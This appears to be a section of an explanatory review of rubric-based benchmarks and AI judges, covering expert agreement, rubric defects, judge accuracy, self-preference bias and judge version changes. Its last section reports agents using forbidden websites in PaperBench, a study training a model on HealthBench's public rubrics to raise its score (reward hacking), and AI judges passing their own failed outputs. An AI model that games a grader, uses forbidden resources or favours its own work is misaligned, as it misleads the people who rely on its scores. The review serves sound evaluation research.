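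Agents received each task in different forms with the same rubric. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.86, the best of ten models, on detailed questions that named the aspects to cover. It scored 0.67 on short, everyday versions of the questions, where no model scored above 0.68. The team sees the drop as a measure of planning, because the agent has to work out what to research. Some of the drop is probably unavoidable, since the rubric still covers aspects that the short question leaves out and that a reasonable reader might not want.

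GPT-5.6 Terra earned about 94% of the available points for analysis and 79% of those for evidence when given the detailed question, and 77% and 58% when given the short one. So on written reports, at least, this agent was worse at finding evidence than at reasoning about it. KNOWS adds demands such as layout, which may explain why its agents had so much trouble after the search.

GPT-5.6 Terra also scored 0.68 on the detailed questions without web access. Many of the criteria only require the right fact to appear in the report, and a model can supply some of those facts from memory. Mind2Web 2 would usually give no credit for the same facts without a link to a page that supports them.

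## Whether the criteria capture what experts care about

A poor rubric can produce a misleading score even when the judge applies it well. In the cat-sitting example, two vets might disagree about whether a note "explains what to do if the cat refuses food". The rubric might have no criterion about the signs of low blood sugar, so a note that left them out would lose no points. It might also give the page limit more weight than the insulin dose. Repeated grading shows whether experts agree on verdicts, and their comments on finished work show what the criteria leave out. The weights need justification from outside the rubric, such as medical research or the views of other experts.

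### Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench's meta-evaluation, where a case is one reply graded on one criterion. Because most verdicts are "met", two graders would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. The physicians' 77.5% agreement therefore gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of these differences by splitting the variance of the verdicts (a measure of how much they differ from one another) into three parts.

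| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything specific to the case | 81.8% |

Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict or lenient physicians are evidently not the main cause of the disputes.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between replies that they agree on. If two physicians both pass a good reply and both fail a bad one, for example, the difference between the replies counts as specific to the case. For yes/no verdicts, the variance between two graders of the same case is half their disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. By this rough calculation, about 60% of the variation comes from physicians who disagree about the same reply, and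 the rest comes from differences between cases that they agree on.

The criterion explains even less of the variance in which cases physicians dispute, between 3.6% and 6.9% depending on the statistical model. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise agreement much, but their data don't establish this. The analysis only compares 34 criteria with each other, so if all of them were equally vague, it would show no difference between them even though clearer wording might raise agreement.

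### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involve. In some of these, the user left out something important, such as the name of the tablet that made them dizzy. In others, the user gave all the relevant information, but the medical question has no settled answer.

| Conversation | Cases | Share disputed |
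|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55 compared with no uncertainty. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 28.0% corresponds to odds of 0.39 and 13.2% to 0.15. Medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians can apparently agree that a reply describes an open question fairly, even if they would answer the question differently.

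It is less clear that the missing information itself causes the disputes. Replies to incomplete questions are probably graded on different criteria, such as whether they ask for the right details, and those criteria may be harder to judge. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disputes. Even if missing information were the cause, adding it to every conversation would be a poor remedy, because HealthBench includes incomplete questions to test whether a model asks for the details it needs.

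### What two graders can show

Exactly two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases. Two verdicts per case are enough to estimate the overall dispute rate, because chance differences average out over 29,511 cases, but they reveal little about any single case. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority to show which of them holds the unusual view.

Agreement between two graders can also hide a division of opinion among physicians. Suppose 70% of physicians would mark a reply as meeting a criterion and 30% would not. Two physicians picked at random would still agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Physicians must be divided in this way on some of the undisputed cases in HealthBench.

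No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in each physician's verdicts from day to day. Inconsistency could be a large part of the problem. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time.

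For ClinConsensus, the Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade replies by 11 models to the same 250 cases, giving 82,500 verdicts per group. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 by model. On the same measure, agreement between physicians in HealthBench ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 by theme. Many ClinConsensus criteria name a particular drug, dose or test result, so the higher agreement is some evidence that specific criteria are easier to agree on than HealthBench's 34 general ones. But both ClinConsensus groups also had checkers, who may have corrected careless grading.

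### Criteria for research that nobody has done

Agreement on verdicts does not show whether a rubric covers the right things. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested coverage directly with 15 open research problems. They recruited ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to one or more of their own papers and stated the conditions it would have to meet. An agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and all of these conditions, and must write the follow-up paper.

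No reference answer exists for such a problem, so the rubric is the only standard. It has three gates:

- **Integrity:** the work contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims, and the numbers in the paper match the logs.
- **Completeness:** the agent has delivered all the required files and records.
- **Sufficiency:** the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

A submission passes a gate only if it meets every criterion in it, and is valid only if it passes all three gates (integrity, completeness and sufficiency). Nine agents made 135 submissions. None were valid, and 114 failed the integrity gate. GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, did best, passing the integrity gate on 11 of its 15 papers, the completeness gate on one and the sufficiency gate on none. If passing a gate required only 90% of its criteria, these figures would rise to 13, eight and four.

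Some of the criteria are probably stricter than a journal's. Required files or records were inadequate in 128 submissions, and one requirement is a timestamped plan written before the experiments. A reader of the finished paper might never ask for the plan, but it helps a grader detect conclusions that the agent chose after seeing the results.

### How many of the scientists' criticisms the rubrics covered

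To check the rubrics, Lee and colleagues gave the original papers' authors three AI-written follow-ups each, without saying which agent wrote them. They split the authors' comments into separate criticisms, then checked whether any criterion addressed each criticism and whether the judge's verdict matched the author's. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Question for the scientist | Criticisms | Addressed by a criterion | Addressed and judged the same way |
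|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal? | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| What major weaknesses would you point out as a reviewer? | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Is it near the quality or impact of your own paper? | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The rubrics covered nearly everything the scientists would have raised in a review, even though the scientists set the conditions before seeing any of the papers. But the rubric and judge together reproduced fewer than half of the scientists' criticisms of scientific quality.

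One scientist complained that a paper on materials modelling summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The rubric had two relevant criteria, and the judge passed both because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist accepted that the comparisons were there but wanted an argument connecting them to the new design, which is much harder to express as a criterion. Another scientist objected that the papers didn't tell a story, and no criterion covered that.

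The perfect result in the first row is limited evidence of agreement, because the test used only criticisms. A judge that failed every submission on every criterion would have matched all of them. The test measures how often the rubric and judge miss a fault, but not how often they find one where the scientist sees none. The scientists who commented on the papers had also helped set the standard, and another expert in the same field might have raised different objections.

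Lee and colleagues use their rubrics to check necessary conditions and leave scientific merit to human reviewers. The evidence supports that division. A submission that fails the rubric probably has a real fault, but one that passes could still be uninteresting.

### Criteria from a clinical guideline

HealthBench relies on physicians' judgment for both its criteria and its weights. *GAPS* relies on published evidence, in this case an American guideline on the most common type of lung cancer. Its 92 questions have 1,691 criteria, which an AI agent wrote in four steps:

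1. Software collects the guideline, the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and one further level of citations. The collection is then frozen.
2. The agent turns each question into a formal query that names the type of patient, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome.
3. It searches the guideline first, then systematic reviews, clinical trials and weaker kinds of study.
4. It turns what it finds into criteria and records the sources.

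Positive criteria fall into three tiers: must-have, should-have and nice-to-have. Negative criteria cover errors of increasing severity. A single critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, sets the whole score to zero.

The best argument for basing criteria on guidelines is that anyone can trace a criterion to its source. If a model's developer disputes a criterion, both sides can read the guideline, whereas one physician's preference may have no written basis. The process is also easy to repeat when the guideline changes.

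Guidelines don't cover every patient, however. The GAPS team gives the example of a woman in her second trimester of pregnancy with a small lung nodule, for whom there is no direct recommendation. They excluded cases with no adequate evidence and kept those with partial evidence, but only seven of the 92 questions rest on partial evidence. GPT-5 averaged 0.45 on those seven and about 0.70 on the others. The case for using expert opinion is strongest for patients whom the evidence doesn't cover, because physicians still have to treat them and a panel of specialists can write criteria for them.

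A frozen guideline also goes out of date. If a new trial shows that another drug works better, a reply that recommends that drug can't earn credit for doing so. The reply may lose points, because GAPS applies a small penalty to any passage that matches none of the positive criteria. A physician who has read the trial could change the criterion.

Guidelines also vary by country. ClinConsensus tells its physicians to prefer Chinese guidelines, then East Asian ones, then those for broader populations. It also discourages recommending drugs that China has not approved. Rubrics from two countries could therefore grade the same reply differently and both be right for their own patients.

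GAPS doesn't fully solve the problem of how to weight criteria either. It gives no numerical values for its tiers, and an AI agent decides which tier a criterion belongs to. A guideline gives the strength of the evidence for a treatment, but rarely indicates how many points an answer should lose for omitting a follow-up scan. GAPS reports 90% agreement with five senior clinicians on whether replies met the criteria, but this doesn't show that the criteria or tiers were right.

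### A minimum set by physicians' own answers

ClinConsensus avoids choosing weights by counting all its criteria equally. It gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten of them, a threshold Zheng and colleagues based on the average number that physicians' own answers met. The threshold has a sensible purpose, since a reply that makes a few correct points may be useless as a whole. Basing it on real answers is also less arbitrary than choosing a round number.

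But the median physician answer met only nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. The most likely reason is that the rubrics ask for more than physicians normally write. Zheng and colleagues present the threshold as a reference point for coverage, not a universal standard of safety.

Counting all the criteria equally also gives a reply as much credit for a disclaimer as for the right drug, so a developer could raise a model's score without improving its medical advice. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria, which cover things like polite communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those specific to the case. All 11 models showed this gap.

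### Weights that rank criteria backwards

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics give the most weight to the most important criteria. They used 60 rubrics that experts wrote for professional work and command-line tasks. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 12 rubrics, the panel's votes didn't distinguish between the criteria. In 10 of the other 48, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight.

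However, GPT-5.5 simulated the panel, playing five expert roles for each task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for a report on emergency heart care. The result shows that the model's votes on what matters often differ from the weights experts assigned, and the experts may have been right. Human specialists would need to vote on the same criteria to settle which weights are better.

In a related analysis that depends less on the exact ranking, Aich and colleagues calculated how much of the total score a response could keep if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others. The worst case for each rubric left an average of 95% of the score.

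### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Backward weights are one of nine failure types in RIFT, a catalogue by Aich and colleagues. The table illustrates the types with invented criteria for the cat-sitting note.

| Failure type | Defective version | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The note is helpful" | "The note lists the injections in order of time" |
| No basis for checking | "States the correct dose" | "States the dose as 2 units" |
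| Bundled requirements | "States the dose and the injection times" | One criterion for each |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about low blood sugar | Add "lists the signs of low blood sugar" |
| Wrong objective | "Recommends a brand of cat food" | Delete it |
| Too rigid | "Gives the vet's number in the first line" | "Gives the vet's number" |
| Redundancy | "States the dose" and "says how much insulin to give" | Keep one |
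| Easy to game | "Mentions insulin at least five times" | "Explains how to give the injection" |
| Wrong weights | The page limit counts for more than the dose | Give the dose more weight |

The original rubric for the note bundled the dose and the injection times into one criterion with a weight of 4. A note with the right dose but no injection times would earn nothing for that criterion. With two separate criteria worth 2 points each, the same note would earn 2 points.

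Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured the effect of this repair on HealthBench Professional by splitting the bundled criteria, dividing the points equally and having the same AI judge regrade the same replies. Criteria that required "all of the following" had been too harsh, and splitting them raised scores by 18.9 points in the affected conversations. Criteria that required "at least one of the following" had given full credit for a single item, and splitting them lowered scores by 8 to 16 points.

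Across the whole benchmark, these effects partly cancelled out. When Dixit and Hosseini split every bundle, the scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their order stayed the same. Bundled criteria are therefore a bigger problem for judging how good a reply is than for comparing models.

Splitting a criterion doesn't always improve it. A physician who writes "recommends at least one of these two painkillers" may want the reply to recommend only one, but after the split that reply would lose half the points. A cat owner might also decide that a dose without injection times is useless, even though the split would give it partial credit. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that only clinicians can say which version matches the intended standard.

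It is also unclear how common these defects are. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of HealthBench Professional's 1,135 criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong objective, and 29.6% as bundled. Another model flagged only 11.4% as bundled. Dixit and Hosseini tried five models, which agreed poorly on which criteria were defective (average kappas ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of defect), and no physicians checked the flags.

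AI reviewers may also find too much fault. Aich and colleagues inserted known defects into their 60 expert rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time overall, but it recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound. Some of the originals may have had real faults, but probably not most. A statistical classifier reached 75.0% accuracy, but it compared each damaged rubric with its original, which someone writing a new rubric would not have.

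### Criteria that models write

Writing a benchmark takes experts a lot of time. ClinConsensus estimates that a physician spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and a second physician spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. Models can draft criteria in minutes, but they make mistakes. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics from scientists' proposals, and the scientists then made 112 edits, which show the kinds of mistakes it made.

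One draft criterion, for a method of modelling atoms in metals, required the software setting "bzeroflag=1". The scientist replaced it with the physical condition that the setting enforces, that an isolated atom has zero energy. Under the draft, an agent that met this condition without using the setting could have failed. Another criterion accepted only the literature on one narrow class of methods as a basis for the new design. The scientist widened it to physics, chemistry and applied mathematics.

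Both drafts were too rigid, and a non-specialist would have had trouble noticing. The same scientist also removed two whole topics from the conditions for success, one of them the method's speed. Claude had included plausible goals that the scientist didn't consider necessary.

PaperBench and QUEST also report faults in model-written rubrics. GAPS, whose rubrics are the most fully automated of these, still calls human validation essential.

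The coverage results from *Into the Unknown* suggest that a model's draft can become a good rubric after a specialist corrects it. Lee and colleagues didn't test the uncorrected drafts against the scientists' criticisms, so the results don't show how much of that coverage came from the model and how much from the edits.

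## How accurately AI judges apply the criteria

An AI judge can give the wrong verdict even when the criterion is sound. In one case from Peng and colleagues' data, a research report had to use only information from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the report because the report stated that time frame, but the model overlooked older evidence in the text.

### RuVerBench: 2,458 verdicts on agents' work

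RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues' test of AI judges, contains 2,458 cases, each consisting of an agent's output, one criterion and a human label. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 cases and the full records of coding agents in 843. Paid annotators and an internal team labelled every case separately (kappa 0.808), and the researchers settled disagreements by going back to the evidence.

In the coding cases, 698 of the 843 criteria are met, so the table uses balanced accuracy, which gives a judge that always answers "met" only 50%. It shows percentages for six of the 18 judges and, for comparison, the average of the two human groups.

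| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge in each column is about as accurate as the annotators. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the annotators' own labels became the standard wherever the two groups agreed. If both groups made the same mistake, it counted as correct, and a judge that got the case right lost credit. The human average for coding combines two very different scores, 94.8 for the paid annotators and 86.2 for the internal team. GPT-5.4 scored between them.

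These results exclude the roughly 6% of criteria that the team discarded beforehand as ambiguous or unverifiable. A judge in an ordinary benchmark still has to grade such criteria, even if no verdict is clearly right.

### Where the errors are

Coding records are harder to judge than reports, probably because they are about seven times as long and the evidence is scattered among commands, failed attempts and repairs. When grading reports, judges did best on format and worse on facts and reasoning. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1 for judging format and 86.4 for judging logic.

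In coding records, judges scored lowest on criteria about tool use and about rules the agent had to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning but 72.1 on tools. But only about 90 of the coding criteria concern tools, and if most of those are met, each tools score depends heavily on the few that are not.

Peng and colleagues found that AI judges commonly make two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting partial evidence. One judge passed a table row because it contained some relevant details, even though it lacked a study's title and the result of a statistical test, both of which the criterion required. The second is adding a requirement that isn't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for copied code because the answer never called the filters a necessary safeguard.

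GPT-5.4 judged coding records strictly and reports leniently, while Claude Opus 4.7 did the opposite. Correcting for a judge's strictness on reports could therefore make its verdicts on code less accurate.

The three leading judges also often made different mistakes. On average, two of them shared 16.1% of their errors on reports and 20.6% on coding records, so a second judge could catch many of the first one's mistakes. But that doesn't make their errors independent. If two judges each erred at random on 7% of cases, they would share only about 4% of their combined errors.

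### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues used a fifth of the data to test ways of running a judge. A prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six judges they tested, by 9.2. They still conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to prompts. This subset has only about 170 coding criteria, perhaps 30 of them labelled "not met", so a few verdicts can move a score by several points.

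Batching, or asking for verdicts on several criteria in one request, saves money because the judge reads the output only once. On research reports, its effect on accuracy was small and mixed. On coding records, every judge lost accuracy, often by more than 15 points, once a request contained four or five criteria. The sample was small, but these losses are too large and consistent to be due to chance.

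Another option is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge is right about a criterion 90% of the time. With three independent votes, the majority is right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If the judge is right only 10% of the time because it misunderstands the criterion, taking the majority of three votes lowers the chance of a correct verdict to 3%.

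Three to five votes raised most judges' scores on coding records by up to about four points, and more votes added little. GPT-OSS-120B, however, was usually wrong on 19.8% of the coding criteria. Voting removed its occasional correct verdicts on those criteria, and its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

### Shorter answers are not always easier: RubricEval

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on chatbots' replies to instructions, such as a request with several constraints on content and format. Four judges first graded each reply on its full checklist, and the team kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The judges then graded those criteria one at a time. The 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the rest, and the 1,452 on which those two agreed became the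 hard set.

GPT-4o, a popular judge in benchmarks of this kind, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set, where guessing would score 50%. o3 had the best score on the hard set, 84.8%, but it had helped to set the labels. People who checked 160 labels from both sets agreed with 85% of them. If the other 15% are wrong, even a perfect judge would score only about 85%, so the benchmark can't measure how much the best judges could still improve.

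Judges were more accurate when they graded one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 82.2% that way and 70.4% with whole checklists. The design exaggerates this difference, because the team had selected criteria that judges graded inconsistently when using whole checklists, and had labelled the easy ones by grading them individually. But RuVerBench has human labels, and its batching test also suggests that grading criteria together reduces accuracy for long records.

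The choice of judge can also change a benchmark's result. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same replies from one model. When the judges graded each whole checklist at once without writing out their reasoning, the model's score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they graded each criterion separately and wrote out their reasoning first, the gap shrank to 12 points.

### Verdicts that change with the other criteria

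*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines rubric interference, one reason batching causes problems. It occurs when a judge's verdict on a criterion changes because of the other criteria in the same request. The researchers compared verdicts on criteria judged alone with verdicts on the same criteria judged in a group. They also shuffled the order of the criteria and added others from unrelated tasks.

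On a test set of about 50 HealthBench conversations, with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all of its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Randomness explains little of the disagreement, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a request.

Interference between criteria graded together makes a judge inconsistent, but not necessarily less accurate. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of HealthBench criteria when it graded them separately and 81.5% when it graded them together. The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it graded them together. GPT-4.1 is itself an imperfect judge, so agreement with it doesn't establish which method is better.

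The researchers also trained judges to give the same verdicts when grading several criteria together as they give when grading each one separately. On a test of scientific answers, the share of answers on which all of Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched rose from 22% to 59%. The training had no such effect on Qwen3-32B's HealthBench verdicts, and it can't correct a mistake that the judge also makes when it sees the criterion alone. HealthBench's standard procedure avoids interference between criteria by sending each one in its own request.

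### Cheaper judges with the same blind spots

Separate requests cost more, which makes cheaper judges attractive. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast language models. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The comparison uses 5,003 human-labelled verdicts from seven benchmarks, divided into nine sets.

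Each decision model was significantly less accurate than a language model in at most six of 27 comparisons. On HealthBench, Jev matched the physicians' majority verdict 77.1% of the time, compared with 79.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 70.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. Jev graded everything for about six cents, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost around $20 when it graded one criterion at a time.

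Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether language models would catch Jev's mistakes, since the two kinds of judge work very differently. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, all on graded scales, the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. Human raters had disagreed on most of these cases, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that lost a close vote among the raters.

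The overlap limits how much combining judges can help. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model grades everything and passes uncertain cases to a language model. This usually saved money, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the cut-off for "uncertain" chosen in hindsight. Majority votes among the judges didn't reliably beat the best single judge either.

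### Flaws planted in research agents' work

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) handles uncertain labels differently. An AI model inserted one flaw, such as an unsupported claim or a misread search result, into each of a set of records and reports from research agents. Two people checked that the flaw was present in the altered version and absent from the original (kappa 0.86). The set has 140 flaws in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in final reports.

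A judge grades the two versions separately and succeeds only if it scores the original higher. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate for reasoning flaws (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest for tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%).

A tie counts as a failure, so these figures don't mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. A judge that detects a small flaw in a long record may still give both versions four out of five. The results also aren't comparable with RuVerBench's, where the judge answers one specific question, because the rubric here consists of general dimensions of quality and doesn't specify which fault to look for.

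Judges did much better when they graded individual steps or passages than when they gave an overall grade. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. A judge giving an overall grade can therefore miss a flaw that it is able to detect, which is a good argument for specific criteria. But even when they graded the flawed step or passage directly, the judges missed more than 40% of the flaws.

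### How errors add up

The effect of a judge's errors on a score depends on how the benchmark combines the verdicts. Mind2Web 2's rubrics have 34 leaf criteria on average. If an answer meets all 34 and each verdict has an independent 99% chance of being right, the judge will mark the answer as perfect 71% of the time (0.99³⁴). At 95% accuracy per verdict, that falls to 17%.

Judges mark flawed answers as perfect too rarely to make up for this. If an answer fails one of the 34 criteria, the judge marks it as perfect only if it misses that failure and gets the other 33 verdicts right, which happens less than 1% of the time at either level of accuracy. So if half of an agent's answers were perfect and the other half each failed one criterion, its measured full success rate would be about 36% with the better judge and 9% with the worse one.

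A judge's errors are not fully independent. If they are concentrated in a few confusing answers, more correct answers get full marks than if the errors were spread at random. Correct answers are also more likely to get full marks on short rubrics, which give the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. People fully completed 54% of the Mind2Web 2 tasks they tried, which would be very unlikely if the judge wrongly rejected 5% of correct leaves (the individual checks in a rubric) at random. That result is consistent with the 99.03% judge accuracy that Mind2Web 2 reports, although clustered errors could also explain it.

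Partial scores are much less sensitive to random errors. An answer that meets 24 of 34 equally weighted criteria has a true score of 70.6%. If a judge mistakenly rejects 5% of met criteria and passes 5% of unmet ones, it will on average reject 1.2 met criteria and pass 0.5 unmet ones, so the expected score is 68.5%. Chance moves the score for a single answer by about four points either way, but moves the average over 100 such answers by only about 0.4 points.

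Averaging scores over many answers doesn't remove a judge's systematic leniency. Suppose a judge passes every criterion that an answer meets and a fifth of those it doesn't. An agent that meets 24 of 34 criteria would then average 76.5% instead of 70.6%, and testing 1,000 more answers wouldn't bring that average closer to the correct score. Leniency also raises weak agents' scores more. An agent that meets only ten of the criteria would average 43.5% instead of 29.4%, so the gap between the two agents would shrink from 41 points to 33.

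Researchers can correct for a judge's leniency by measuring it on a sample that people have graded. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, fixed the wording of each rubric, made the judge cite evidence, and calibrated its scores on 200 human-graded texts. With this method, GPT-4o's agreement with human essay scores was 0.71 on a kappa measure, up from 0.44 when it only read the rubric and gave a score. Other methods sometimes did better, and the calibration has to be repeated for a new judge or a new kind of text.

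### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge can also be lenient towards particular models, which distorts rankings. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this first on criteria that software can check, such as whether a program passes a certain test. For criteria that an output failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own output with how often it wrongly passed an unrelated model's output.

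On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failure of its own as one by another model. Such errors were rare, since GPT-5 was right on 97% of all verdicts. Part of the ratio also reflects difficulty, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Among outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in all three groups with data for GPT-5.

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five judges, adjusting for each judge's general leniency. By this measure, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. Gemma 3 4B also favoured larger models in its family, but GPT-5 did not favour OpenAI's open model, and the Llama models showed no clear preference for their own answers. The comparison involved no physicians, so GPT-5 may sometimes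 have been right when the majority was wrong.

An AI judge that gives its own work a bonus of four or five points can change a ranking. In PaperBenchX, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 2.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, and it was also the judge on the criteria that programs couldn't check. How much it favours its own work is unknown, but a neutral judge would have made its lead more convincing.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. The judges seem to favour answers that resemble what they would write, whether or not they know the author. Better criteria may not be enough to remove the bias either, since it appears even when software can determine the correct verdict. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from different model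 families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. They also found more bias on negative criteria, which HealthBench uses to penalise harmful advice.

### When the judge changes

Benchmarks stay in use after their judge models are replaced, and a new judge can change the scores even if the agents' work stays the same. The newer judge isn't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges in two model families and found only one upgrade that reliably improved accuracy, from a very small Qwen3 model to the next size up. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the judge's agreement with human essay scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more with Sonnet 4.6.

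Researchers can't correct old scores by assuming that newer judges are stricter. A new judge can also stop distinguishing good work from bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, and the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The switch also changed more than half of the selection of top 30% proposals.

Using the same version of a judge prevents these jumps, but some randomness remains. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and found that rankings could change between runs of the same version. A benchmark also can't keep using a version that its provider has withdrawn.

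A safer way to compare results over time is to save every agent's output and have the new judge regrade all of it. Coding benchmarks would need to save the full record of each run and its files, and web benchmarks would need to save the cited pages as they looked at the time. Regrading puts old and new agents on the same scale, but it doesn't correct any bias the judge has towards one model family.

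## Gaming, leaked answers and training on the rubric

Even accurate grading doesn't show how an agent met the criteria. A score can rise because the agent had access to the answers, because its output fits the wording of a criterion but not its purpose, or because its developer trained it to produce output that a judge scores highly. All of these can happen without deliberate cheating.

### Answers on the web and in training data

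For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues used a program to search the agents' logs for forbidden websites, such as those with the original authors' code, and a person reviewed the matches. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs this way. The true number of violations could be higher, because the program detects only the addresses on its list and an agent may find the same code elsewhere.

Reading the logs also can't reveal what a model learned before the run. Almost all the PaperBench papers have their original code online. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent to have affected the models of early 2025, but warned that later models might have learned the solutions. The papers date from 2024, so this is now a serious concern. The original code is often incomplete, so remembering it wouldn't earn a model full marks, but it could help with the code leaves.

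Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence of this effect in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. In their task set, Replica, agents must rebuild a figure that the team has removed from a paper. Every agent they tested did worse on newer papers. Models have probably read less about those papers, but newer experiments also tend to need more computing power, so the trend doesn't prove that memory helped.

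A public rubric reveals more than a public paper because it states the exact criteria the grader applies. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench's public rubrics to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, and its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4. They disclosed this; otherwise, a reader might have compared the 47.4 with the score of a model that had never trained on the benchmark.

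Each of the usual defences leaves a gap, and some make scores harder for outsiders to check.

| Defence | Example | What can still go wrong | Cost to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the rubric during the run | PaperBench, Replica | The model may have trained on a published rubric | None, if the rubric is public |
| Block sites and search the logs | PaperBench | The agent finds a copy elsewhere or remembers the code | They need the full logs to confirm that a run was clean |
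| Keep test tasks private | Mind2Web 2, at first | The tasks may leak | They can't check the scores themselves |

Mind2Web 2 began with 10 public tasks and 120 private ones. Ten tasks are enough to show outsiders how the grading works but far too few to check a score, since each task changes the success rate by ten percentage points. The grading scripts for the other 120 are now public, so outsiders can rerun the grading, but developers can also train on the scripts. Tasks whose answers change over time are still partly protected, because a memorised price or hotel vacancy soon goes out of date.

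Starace and colleagues keep a separate set of papers for OpenAI's internal use. Only OpenAI could use this set to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public papers.

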